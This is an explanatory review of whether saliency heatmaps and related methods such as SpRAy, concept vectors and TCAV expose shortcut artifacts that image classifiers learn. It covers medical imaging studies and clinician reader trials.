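Nunnari and colleagues programmed their software to look for brightness along the border, and Winkler and colleagues drew the ink themselves, so neither team's heatmaps could reveal an artifact that nobody had suspected. The best argument for heatmaps is that a computer can make one for every image in a dataset, group similar heatmaps and show a person any unusual group, without anyone having to suspect a particular artifact beforehand.

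*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind, called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Researchers use the name for classifiers that get the right answer from a cue that happens to accompany it.

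### Sorting heatmaps by machine

SpRAy starts with a heatmap for every image of one class. The team made these with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the network's output score and passes it back through the layers. Each neuron's share $R_j$ goes to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron whose share is 8, they receive 6 and 2. At the end, the pixels' shares add up to the output score.

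The team then shrank each heatmap to a list of 400 numbers by adding up the values within each cell of a 20×20 grid. Grids from 5×5 to 50×50 gave similar results.

The software then builds a graph by linking each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is about the logarithm of the number of images. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if not, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix holding each map's number of links. The matrix $L=D-W$, called the graph Laplacian, reveals how many groups there are. To see why, give every map $i$ a number $u_i$. Then

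$$u^{T}Lu=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}(u_i-u_j)^2$$

This sum is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If the graph is in one piece, every map must have the same number. If it is in two pieces, each piece can have its own. The number of eigenvalues of $L$ that equal zero is therefore the number of separate pieces. (The team used a rescaled version of $L$, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

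Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are close to zero instead of exactly zero. The number of small eigenvalues before a sudden jump, called an eigengap, suggests how many groups there are. A standard clustering algorithm assigns each heatmap to a group, and a person then looks at the images and heatmaps in each group.

### A hundred moles, twelve with a patch

Suppose a dataset has 100 images of harmless moles, 12 of which have a coloured patch in the top left corner. The network relies on the patch when there is one and on the mole otherwise. We can simplify each heatmap to two numbers, the share of relevance in the centre and the share in the corner. Heatmaps for images without a patch are close to (0.9, 0.1), and those for images with a patch are close to (0.3, 0.7).

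The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each map is linked to its five nearest neighbours. Patch maps and ordinary maps are about 0.85 apart. If maps of the same kind are never more than 0.1 apart, all five links from each of the 12 patch maps go to other patch maps, and the 88 ordinary maps link only to one another. Setting $u_i=1$ for the patch maps and $u_i=0$ for the ordinary maps makes the sum zero, so $L$ has a second zero eigenvalue. If the links connect all the maps within each group, the third eigenvalue is above zero and the software reports two groups. Anyone who looks at the images in the smaller group will see 12 moles, each with a patch beside it.

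A person who looked at ten randomly chosen heatmaps would have a 26% chance of seeing no patch maps. On average they would see 1.2, and a single odd map is easy to dismiss.

The method has more trouble with very rare cues. If only four images had a patch, each patch map would have three others like it, so at least two of its five links would lead to ordinary maps. The method also has trouble with very common cues. If all 100 images had a patch, the maps would form one group and none would stand out. In the early COVID-19 data, for example, a cue shared by every positive X-ray might not produce a separate cluster.

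### Copyright tags and blue borders

Lapuschkin's team tried SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 everyday photographs in 20 classes. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom. An older classifier, based on Fisher vectors instead of a deep network, had learned to rely on the tag. It no longer recognised the horse in a photograph after the team removed the tag, and it labelled a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's photograph.

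SpRAy separated the horse photographs into four groups. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained photographs with the tag, in portrait and landscape format. But the researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps. So the example shows that looking at individual heatmaps can reveal an artifact in a widely used dataset, and that SpRAy can find it again.

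The aeroplane photographs are better evidence for SpRAy. The team had also trained a deep network that needed square images, so they had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the edge pixels. Aeroplane photographs often have clear sky at those edges, so the filling produced smooth blue stripes. They had looked through heatmaps of all 20 classes without noticing that the network used these stripes. SpRAy found unusually large eigengaps for aeroplanes, and one small cluster contained heatmaps that were bright along the top and bottom edges.

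Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion by filling the space in other ways. Each alternative lowered the average aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes, and random noise lowered it most. In photographs without an aeroplane, stripes of a suitable plain colour raised the score.

Nobody had suspected the stripes, people had missed them in the heatmaps, and the edits confirmed that they mattered. But the photographs weren't medical, and the researchers had created the stripes themselves while preparing the images. Someone reviewing the code used to prepare them might also have suspected the problem.

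Larger datasets need more automation, because checking the eigenvalues of a thousand classes by hand is tedious. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, ranked the classes of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, by how clearly their heatmaps fell into separate clusters. To score each class, they clustered its heatmaps in several ways, compared the distance between clusters with the spread inside them each time, and averaged the results.

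To check the ranking, the researchers examined the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones by hand. A high score was a good sign of an artifact, but a low score didn't rule one out. The cues they found included watermarks on photographs of garbage trucks and cartons, and mannequin heads in photographs of stoles. In a test with artificially coloured digits, the method also failed to flag one colour that a network had apparently learned to use.

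### Coloured patches beside harmless moles

The ISIC archive has a natural version of the toy example. Some of its images show a brightly coloured patch, or band-aid, on the skin next to the lesion. According to Anders and colleagues, the patches in the 2019 edition appear only in the class of ordinary moles, so a network can learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless. Unlike surgical ink, a patch could therefore cause a doctor who relies on the network to miss a melanoma.

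A patch can be a useful shortcut even if most images don't have one. Suppose 40% of the benign images had a patch and none of the malignant ones did. A classifier that only looked for patches would have an AUC of 0.70, by the formula for a single cue.

Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, describe an experiment in which Nauta and colleagues (2021) trained the VGG16 network on ISIC images where only benign lesions had patches. Nauta's team then tested the effect of the patches by pasting them onto images that had none, and by using software to erase existing ones and fill the gap with imitation skin. The network based its benign answers partly on the patches. Pasting them onto images of malignant lesions significantly increased the number of misdiagnoses.

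Anders's team studied the same artifact through the network's internal activations. They trained VGG16 on the 2019 images, holding out a tenth for testing, and it classified 82% of the held-out images correctly. They then collected its activations for images with and without patches and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The weights of that classifier form a *concept activation vector*, a direction in activation space that is supposed to represent "patch". When they added this vector to the activations of every training image at the tenth layer of the convolutional part, the average probability of "ordinary mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94.

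This is weaker evidence than pasting in a patch, because it is hard to know what a direction represents. At the fourth layer, the direction also raised the average probability to 0.94, but heatmaps of what it responded to were diffuse and partly covered the mole itself. At the tenth layer, the heatmaps matched the patches closely. The researchers used these heatmaps to check whether they had isolated the right cue, rather than to discover one.

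It isn't clear who noticed the patches first. Anders and colleagues introduce them as a known problem with the dataset and don't credit SpRAy or any other heatmap method with finding them. Nauta's team must have known about the patches before training, since they divided the images by whether they contained one. Rieger and colleagues (2020) developed a related method, which penalises a network during training when its explanations differ from what people expect. The method can correct a network's reliance on patches, but only after someone has decided that patches shouldn't count.

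The patches are brightly coloured and easy to see beside a mole without a heatmap, so people may well have noticed them while looking through the images. But they couldn't tell from the images alone whether a network used the patches.

### Rulers, pacemakers and a pre-trained X-ray network

Researchers have since tried to make such searches less laborious. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) extended Reveal2Revise, a framework that looks for artifacts, models each one, corrects the network and evaluates it again. They applied it to four medical tasks: detecting melanoma, finding abnormalities in the digestive tract, recognising enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and detecting heart disease from electrocardiograms.

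The search can group unusual heatmaps, as SpRAy does, or look for unusual neurons and directions inside the network. Once a person has recognised a few images with an artifact, the software computes a concept vector $h$ from them and gives every other image a score:

$$s=h^{T}a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ stands for the network's activations for image $x$. A person checks the images with the highest scores and corrects their labels, and the software recomputes the vector. In the toy example, someone who had spotted three of the patches could find the other nine near the top of the list instead of searching through all 97 remaining images.

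The team says the method can locate "known data artifacts", and gives as examples rulers and band-aids in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays. But a pacemaker, like a chest tube, is a shortcut and not an artifact. It is also not an arbitrary cue for an enlarged heart, because people who need a pacemaker have a heart problem.

Some of the artifacts in the study were already in the data, and the researchers added others. The researchers report that correcting the networks made them more robust. This is indirect evidence that the networks had used the artifacts, since removing an unused cue should make little difference.

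Concept vectors could also help with artifacts that have no location. Pahde and colleagues mention slight changes in colour or brightness between scanners, which a heatmap can't localize. A vector can represent such a change if someone has already collected examples of it.

Many groups now build a classifier on top of a network that others have trained on a large dataset without diagnostic labels. If that network has learned to rely on artifacts, every classifier built on it may inherit the problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examines one such network, PubMedCLIP, using COVID-19 X-rays from the NIH and GitHub.

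The researchers wanted to know whether unreliable predictions came from the pre-trained network. They used BiLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that explains why a network rates two images as similar. It revealed that the network had correctly rated some images as similar, but for the wrong reasons. On everyday photographs, other pre-trained networks based similarity on logos or people in the background.

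Maguolo and Nanni had already shown that networks can tell these two collections apart, so the X-ray example doesn't reveal a new artifact. The new finding is that the problem comes from a component that many later classifiers could share.

### Turning heatmaps into numbers

Instead of clustering heatmaps, a researcher can reduce each one to a number, such as the share of relevance that falls outside the lesion. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a ratio, the average relevance of pixels outside the object divided by the average inside it:

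$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R_p}$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the pixels with positive relevance inside and outside a box drawn around the object. The ratio and the share can give different impressions. If 20 pixels inside the box have a relevance of 4 each and 80 pixels outside have a relevance of 1 each, the ratio is 0.25, which looks reassuring even though half of the total relevance lies outside the box.

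A summary over a whole class can also hide a shortcut that the network uses in only some images. In the toy example, 12 maps have 70% of their relevance in the corner and 88 have 10%, so the average is 17%. Similarly, judging by its average ratio for aeroplanes, the deep network seemed to depend little on the background, although SpRAy had found a cluster of aeroplane images in which it used the blue borders.

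Average heatmaps are better at revealing a cue that the classifier uses in nearly every image of a class. The Fisher vector classifier recognised almost all boats by the water beneath them, and its average heatmap for boats was bright along the bottom.

Pewton's team proposed another numerical summary in a study of dark corners, the black areas that the round lens of a dermatoscope can leave around the edge of an image. They trained a network on 5,512 images without dark corners, half of them melanomas, and tested it on 4,124 images with them. They also tested it after software had painted over the corners using the surrounding colours. These are the results for three sizes of corner:

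| Dark corners | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity, corners painted over | Specificity, corners painted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86% | 32% | 86% | 30% |
| Medium | 91% | 24% | 88% | 30% |
| Large | 99% | 1% | 72% | 50% |

When the images had large dark corners, the network correctly classified only about four of the 423 non-melanoma lesions. Its training images had no dark corners, so it can't have learned to associate them with melanoma. The researchers point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, and the network may have treated the corners the same way. An artifact can therefore cause errors even if it wasn't a shortcut in the training data.

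Dark corners don't explain all of the errors. The AUC was 0.88 on validation images without corners but only 0.63 on test images with small ones, and painting over the small corners didn't help. Something else about the test images must have made them harder. (Sies and colleagues had earlier tested the commercial classifier Moleanalyzer-pro, and found that only large corners significantly reduced its specificity.)

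To measure how much the network looked at the corners, Pewton and colleagues divided each Grad-CAM map into the dark area and the rest, and calculated two numbers for each part. One was the average brightness. The other was the root mean square contrast, which is the standard deviation of the brightness:

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i,j}(I_{ij}-\bar I)^2}$$

The second number, the contrast, is easy to misread because it measures how uneven the brightness is. If all four cells in a corner have a brightness of 0.9, the contrast is 0. If three cells are at 0 and one is at 0.8, the contrast is 0.35, although the average brightness is only 0.2. So only the average can indicate how strongly the map highlights a region.

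Even a good measure of where a heatmap falls wouldn't show whether the diagnosis was right. The researchers also trained networks on images with artificial dark corners, which had either hard edges or realistic blurred ones. When they compared heatmaps for an image with large corners, they judged the network trained with hard-edged corners best because its heatmap was almost entirely on the central region. Yet that network's specificity on images with large corners was just 13%. The network trained with blurred corners had a specificity of 80% but caught only 39% of the melanomas. A single heatmap can't represent a whole test set, so it is a poor basis for deciding that an artifact no longer affects a network's diagnoses.

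### Someone still has to recognise the artifact

A cluster is a set of similar heatmaps, and software can't determine whether what they have in common is legitimate. In ImageNet's "swimming trunks" class, the two clusters that stood out most contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The next most prominent of the 32 clusters showed men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but aren't part of them. Anders and colleagues conclude that "human judgement is still required for a final decision".

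Deciding whether a feature is an artifact is harder in medicine. Most people can see that a copyright tag isn't part of a horse, but deciding whether a network should use a pacemaker or a chest tube takes clinical knowledge. An engineer might mistake a real sign of disease for an artifact, and a radiologist might not recognise a trace of image processing. Pahde and colleagues recommend that model developers and medical experts do this work together.

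Defenders of the method can reply that recognising an artifact is much easier than thinking of it in advance. A viewer can notice that a dozen heatmaps are all bright along the same edges without having blue borders in mind. The aeroplane case supports this, since the researchers missed the borders when they looked at individual maps and saw them once SpRAy had grouped similar maps. The method also reduces thousands of judgements to a few and supplies the images for an edit test.

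This reply is convincing for cues that are visible and stay in one place, but none of the medical studies described here found an unsuspected artifact like the aeroplane borders. The skin patches, rulers and differences between X-ray collections were known problems, so finding them again doesn't show that the method would have revealed them to someone who didn't already know about them. A fairer trial would give the clusters to clinicians and engineers who don't know what is in the data, and give a similar group the same amount of time with the unsorted images.

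## Do heatmaps reveal planted artifacts, and do people notice them?

Researchers working with real hospital data don't know in advance which artifacts a network has learned to use. If the heatmaps show nothing odd, the network may not rely on any artifact, or the heatmaps may have missed one. Several groups have therefore planted artifacts themselves. They paste a tag onto the X-rays of one diagnosis, train a network on the data, and check whether heatmaps highlight the tag.

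When researchers plant a tag, they can use an edit test to confirm that the network relies on it, so they know what a correct heatmap should highlight. They can also train a control network on unaltered images. Suppose a method highlights the tag in 90% of heatmaps from networks that rely on it. This is a strong result if the rate is only 5% for control networks, but if that rate is also 90%, the heatmaps don't help distinguish networks that use the tag from those that don't.

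Planted tags are probably easier to find than real ones, because they often appear on every image of a class, while a real tag is only one of many cues a classifier can use.

### A tag on children's hand X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, using 12,282 training images. In one version of the data, every image in the pre-puberty group had the hospital tag "MGH". Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. The team repeated the experiment with knee X-rays graded for arthritis and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

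To check that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$ and $c$ is the class that had the cue in training, the score is

$$P\big(f(x\text{ with cue})=c\;\big|\;f(x)\neq c\big)$$

If pasting the tag onto 100 X-rays from other age groups changes the network's prediction to pre-puberty for 90 of them, the score is 0.90. The team counted a network as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

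The methods tested were plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradient values at each ReLU on the way back through the network.

To compare two maps $a$ and $b$, they used the structural similarity index. It is calculated in small windows and then averaged:

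$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

The first two columns of numbers below compare maps of tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The last column compares the two networks' maps of untagged X-rays.

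| Method | Network that uses the tag | Clean network | The two networks, no tag in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The first column shows that when the network used the tag and the image contained it, all four methods produced maps moderately or highly similar to the ideal one. Someone who suspected the tag and made heatmaps of tagged images would probably have seen it highlighted.

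However, the second column shows that maps from networks that ignored the tag also resembled the ideal map. Detection therefore depends on the difference between the two columns, which was 0.09 to 0.21 for hands, 0.01 to 0.13 for knees and at most 0.07 for dogs. With plain gradients, the difference for dogs was negative, as maps scored 0.71 for networks that used the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it.

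Some of this similarity may come from the index itself. The formula gives exactly 1 in any window where both maps are black. The ideal map is black except at the tag, so a faint map with few bright pixels can score well without highlighting the tag. That might be why guided backpropagation has the highest value in every column. It is therefore hard to judge the size of the false alarms from these figures, although Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do tend to highlight a tag the model does not use.

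### When nobody suspects the tag

The last column of the table is meant to represent an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. If the two networks' maps look alike on these images, nothing will alert the engineer. The maps looked alike with guided backpropagation, but with the other three methods the similarity was weak by the team's own scale.

That difference is of little use to the engineer, who has only one network and so can't make the comparison. The tag may not have caused it, because two clean networks trained from different random starting points could also produce different maps. The team trained five networks for each condition, but the tables don't compare clean networks with one another.

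The column also measures an unusually hard version of the problem, in which the engineer never sees an image containing the artifact. This does happen when a hospital's test images lack the artifact or when it is rare. But an engineer can see an artifact without having suspected it. In the contaminated hand data, every pre-puberty X-ray had a tag, so an engineer who looked through heatmaps of the training images would soon have come across one.

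Adebayo and colleagues also tested two alternatives to heatmaps, with similar results. One was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept activation vector. They defined concepts for the planted cues and for the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. When they tested the concept for the tag, TCAV revealed the network's reliance on it, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the clean and contaminated networks.

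The other alternative ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It can expose the tag if someone chooses a tagged test image and notices that the most influential training images also have tags. Both methods are more useful for checking an artifact someone already suspects than for discovering an unsuspected one.

### Tags, lines and a covered corner on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion with different methods. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and planted one of three cues: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area covering the lower part of the image. They put the cue on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive X-rays and on none of the negative ones.

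The tag was as common in the test images as in the training images, so the problem couldn't be detected from the AUC. By the formula for a single yes-or-no cue, the tag alone would give an AUC of 0.60 at 20% contamination, 0.75 at 50%, 0.90 at 80% and 1 at 100%. The networks' AUCs also rose with contamination, coming close to 1 at 100%.

To score a map, the team took its brightest 10% of pixels and calculated how much of the planted cue they covered:

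$$\text{sensitivity to the cue}=\frac{\text{cue pixels among the brightest }10\%}{\text{all cue pixels}}$$

A map of random noise would score about 0.1 on this measure. The measure doesn't count bright pixels outside the cue, so if a tag fills 1% of the image, a map can have a perfect score even though nine-tenths of its brightest pixels are somewhere else. It also requires knowing where the cue is, so it tests whether a map detects a cue that is already suspected.

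The team compared six methods. Four were guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME and Gifsplanation, which generates an altered X-ray that changes the network's prediction. The fifth, SHAP, divides the image into regions, hides different combinations of them and estimates how much each region contributes to the output. The sixth, Attri-Net, is itself a classifier. It produces a map for each disease and predicts from that map using a simple logistic regression, so the map is part of the calculation rather than an approximation made afterwards.

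SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag, which fitted inside one of its regions, but had trouble with the thin vertical lines. In the published examples, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way a person could interpret. The gradient methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation covered the cue about equally well whether or not the training data had contained it, which matches the false alarms in the hand X-rays.

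Sun and colleagues scored only images where adding or removing the cue reversed the network's answer, to be sure that the cue had mattered. This complicates the comparison with clean networks. If they applied the same rule to those networks, they kept only the unusual images on which an unfamiliar tag did change the diagnosis, and a heatmap that highlighted the tag on those images would be correct. This doesn't affect the ranking at higher contamination, where SHAP and Attri-Net did best.

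The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that some methods highlight a visible cue when the network uses it, and that guided backpropagation is unreliable on clean networks. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP or Attri-Net, and Sun and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice a cue they didn't already know about.

### Does correcting the map correct the classifier?

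In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) came to doubt their initial assumption that bright areas outside the lungs are the sign of a bad classifier, and that training a network to use only the lungs should therefore fix both the heatmap and the performance.

For their first task, detecting enlarged hearts, they combined X-rays from the NIH and the Spanish PadChest collection. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from the NIH. In the test data, they reversed this. A classifier that used only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.90 on images like the training data and 0.10 on the test images. The second task was detecting pneumonia, and the cue was whether the beam entered from the front or the back. They again reversed the link in the test data.

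The researchers marked the region that the network was supposed to use. For hearts, this was a large circle that excluded the edges of the image. For pneumonia, it was the boxes that doctors had drawn around the disease. They then tried five ways of discouraging the network from using anything else. The simplest was to shuffle the pixels outside the region before training. GradMask and an older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalise gradients outside the region. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell whether the first has received a shuffled image, and trains the first to prevent this. The last, ActDiff, penalises any difference between the network's activations $o$ for the whole image and for the shuffled version:

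$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{shuffled}})-o(x)\rVert_2$$

To score each map, they selected its brightest pixels, as many as the marked region contained. They then calculated the overlap, which is the area shared by the selected pixels and the region divided by the total area the two cover. If half of the selected pixels fall inside the region, the overlap is 0.33. The table gives averages over ten networks, with overlaps from integrated gradients.

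| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Outside pixels shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, no link between cue and disease | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

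ActDiff improved the AUC most on the pneumonia task, from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps got worse. GradMask improved the maps slightly, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than chance.

On the heart task, the classifier with the better heatmaps performed worse. ActDiff's maps had an overlap of 0.58, and its AUC was 0.73. A network trained without any link between hospital and disease had a lower overlap, 0.42, but an AUC of 0.93. Anyone who used heatmaps to certify these two classifiers would have trusted the worse one more.

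Viviano and colleagues suggest that a confounder inside the marked region could explain such results. The circle around the chest removed the edges but, like the lung masks for COVID-19 detectors, couldn't remove differences in contrast. They also note that their datasets were small and had extreme reversals, so the relationship might be closer in other settings.

Heatmap quality and test performance were much more closely linked in an artificial task designed for the study, with better maps accompanying better performance. The network had to count crosses, and a small box in a bottom corner revealed the answer. The box was in a known place, well away from the crosses, which is where a heatmap should be most informative.

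Any heatmap is limited when a cue affects the whole image, because the cue has no particular location to highlight. If a network used the sharpness of the ribs, even a perfectly accurate map would highlight the ribs, and a viewer would see only that the network was looking at the chest. The blurred background in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment was a similar case, although it had a definite location. The blur was hard to see, and for networks that relied on it, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. TCAV also performed poorly on the blur, even when the team tested for it explicitly.

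### How well do heatmaps locate real disease?

People usually suspect an artifact when a heatmap is bright outside the diseased area. That inference depends on heatmaps being bright over the diseased area when the network does use signs of the disease.

Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on ten conditions commonly diagnosed on chest X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. All seven were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the conditions, Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. In the published study, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Grad-CAM fell furthest behind radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM also located disease better when the network was more confident, so its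 maps are least reliable for borderline cases.

An earlier comparison, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), examined eight heatmap methods. All of them located abnormalities less well than networks trained specifically to do so. Another check randomised a network's weights, which destroys what the network has learned and should substantially change any map that explains it. Five of the eight methods failed this check on one dataset and two failed on another.

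Poor localization can make heatmaps unreliable for finding artifacts. Suppose 10 of 100 classifiers rely on something outside the lungs, and heatmaps point outside the lungs for 80% of them. If poor localization makes heatmaps also point there for 30% of the 90 sound classifiers, there would be 8 genuine alarms and 27 false ones, so only 23% of alarms would be genuine.

These benchmarks score a map by how well it matches the radiologist's outline of the disease. If the network is using a metal token instead, an accurate map will highlight the token and get a low score. A low score can therefore mean that the map is inaccurate or that the network is relying on something other than the disease. Planted artifacts help to distinguish the two cases, because the researchers know which part of the image changed the network's answer.

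### What 200 people made of the maps

Similarity scores don't show whether a person would reject a faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw TCAV scores or influential training images, and some saw only the predictions. The researchers told one group about possible artifacts and told the other nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

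| Participants saw | Not told: clean | Not told: uses artifact | Told: clean | Told: uses artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants rejected a faulty classifier, with a median below 3, only when they judged it with TCAV scores after hearing about the artifacts. The researchers concluded that none of the methods worked for people who didn't know what to look for.

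The median ratings support heatmaps slightly more than that conclusion does. People with heatmaps rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the clean one, whether or not they had heard about artifacts, while uninformed people with only the predictions gave both a 4. But 3 is a neutral rating, and someone who gives it might still use the classifier. A one-point difference could also be noise, since informed people with no explanation rated the faulty classifier one point higher than the clean one.

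### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Dog breeds are a poor substitute for X-rays, and these participants lacked doctors' medical knowledge. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians' review of an AI model's logic works, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants as participants. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance asks developers to make that logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, as Malcom and Smith point out in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

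The clinicians read descriptions of real cases of acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

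Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with each kind of model.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could undo more than half of the damage or add to it. Clinicians with a biased model and a heatmap still did clearly worse than they had with no AI, which shows that the heatmaps don't undo all of the damage.

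Some of the heatmaps revealed the problem by highlighting features that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. But a clinician who saw the highlighted bones would have had to realise that bone density indicates age, that age was driving the prediction, and that this was a reason to ignore the prediction. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

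It is debatable how far the result applies to artifacts. Age is a shortcut but not an artifact, and ribs lie across the lungs on a frontal X-ray, so highlighted bones look less suspicious than a highlighted letter in a corner. Clinicians might have done better with a planted token. They were also diagnosing the cases and had not been told to audit the model, although most clinicians would encounter heatmaps this way in practice.

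### Do heatmaps make wrong advice more convincing?

Other reader studies have used incorrect AI advice without planting a shortcut. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes one in which Paul Yi and colleagues asked 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, to read chest X-rays with AI advice. The AI either highlighted the important part of the X-ray or showed similar images from earlier cases. According to Healthcare in Europe, when the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with similar images, compared with 23.6% and 26.1% when it was wrong.

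Highlighting helped physicians accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice. Based on these averages, highlighting would still be the better choice overall unless the AI was wrong in more than three-quarters of cases. A feature can therefore be useful in a clinic without helping people catch a faulty model. According to Yi, physicians tended to trust highlighted advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct.

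A mammography study found that heatmaps helped radiologists resist manipulated AI results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that junior radiologists followed the AI in 41.7% of the cases that researchers had manipulated, but in only 20.0% when they also had Grad-CAM heatmaps. Among the most experienced readers, the rate fell from 30.0% to about one in six. If the heatmap readings came after the readings without heatmaps, as the account suggests, practice may explain part of the improvement. The study also tested manipulated results, not artifacts that a network had learned. A heatmap that contradicts a manipulated result gives readers a clue that they wouldn't get if the network had learned the artifact.

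Heatmaps often improve clinicians' accuracy little beyond what AI predictions alone achieve. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad maps, but the second increase wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on how explanations affect clinicians is limited in general.

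### Trained readers, more maps and better methods

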